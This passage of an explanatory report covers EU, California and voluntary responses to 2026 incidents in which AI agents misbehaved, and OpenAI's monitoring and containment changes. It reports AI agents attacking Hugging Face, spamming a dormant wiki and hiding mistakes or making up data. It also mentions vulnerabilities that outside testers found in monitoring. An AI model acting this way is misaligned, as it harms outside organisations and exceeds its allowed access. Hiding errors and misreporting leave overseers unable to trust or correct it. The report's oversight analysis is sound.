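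According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Its requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisations.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

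It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, and lawyers disputed its scope when the requests became public (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the Act's strongest powers do not apply at the stage when all of the summer's attacks took place.

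Companies can also follow an EU code of practice that includes reporting serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, those reports go to the AI Office and national authorities rather than the public, and the code's categories don't clearly cover misconduct that does no measurable harm, such as OpenAI's agents filling a dormant wiki with posts. The article also mentions reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, after 15 states demanded that evidence be preserved.

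### Voluntary reports and independent investigations

On 16 September, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose model behaviour that departs from what it intended. OpenAI released it with six reports on the previous six months. The reported cases include models that hid mistakes and made up data, according to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

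These reports give the public information that American law does not require and that European regulators might not publish. But OpenAI chooses what to include and can change its framework. Openness can also disadvantage a company because, as Arnold and Llerena note, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Readers therefore can't learn from six reports how often OpenAI's models misbehave, or whether they do so more often than a rival's.

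An outside investigation can reveal more than a company's own summary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. On 28 July, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's investigation in depth.

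The researchers would first establish what the agents did, under what conditions, and whether the agents would have gone further in others. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the company's planned fix would address it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also remove parts of that data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

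The August investigation of OpenAI's agents met only part of this standard because it did not cover the model's training. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR would reserve it for the worst cases. METR's spring assessment documented 44 incidents across the industry, which a single team would need almost four years to investigate at a month each.

| Arrangement | Force | Who gets the information | Status in early December 2026 |
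|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Legal duty | California officials | In force, but arguably did not cover the July attack |
| EU AI Act | Legal duty, backed by fines | The Commission's AI Office | Replies under assessment, no formal proceedings |
| OpenAI's reporting framework | Voluntary promise | The public | Six reports published at its launch in September |
| METR's proposal | Recommendation | Independent researchers | Partly followed in the August investigation |

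### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release next and moved staff to security and alignment. In an interview quoted by the blog thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The pause lasted two weeks for Astra, the company's next model. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, while the company used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

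The company also isolated the weights of the internal model behind most of the attack. It adopted stricter rules on internet access and on who can access model weights, and it now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It is changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, since impossible tasks set off the attack.

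OpenAI now has clearer rules about when staff must escalate a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The most relevant change for containment is that staff must now justify continuing after the most severe alerts: they have to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff let the test continue after a warning. The new rule would have made a difference only if OpenAI had classed that warning as one of the most severe, and the company has not claimed that it would have.

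Outsiders can verify some of OpenAI's claims. In October, people from METR and Redwood Research finished a three-week test of its internal monitoring and reported several new vulnerabilities, so they were able to publish unwelcome results. The assessors that OpenAI announced in November may be able to check more. The only public evidence for the training pause and the 30-minute rule is OpenAI's own statements.

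The law does little to fill that gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, applies to models the company has released but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. Publishing the number of severe alerts and the time staff took to pause each run would let outsiders judge the 30-minute rule without revealing how the monitoring works.
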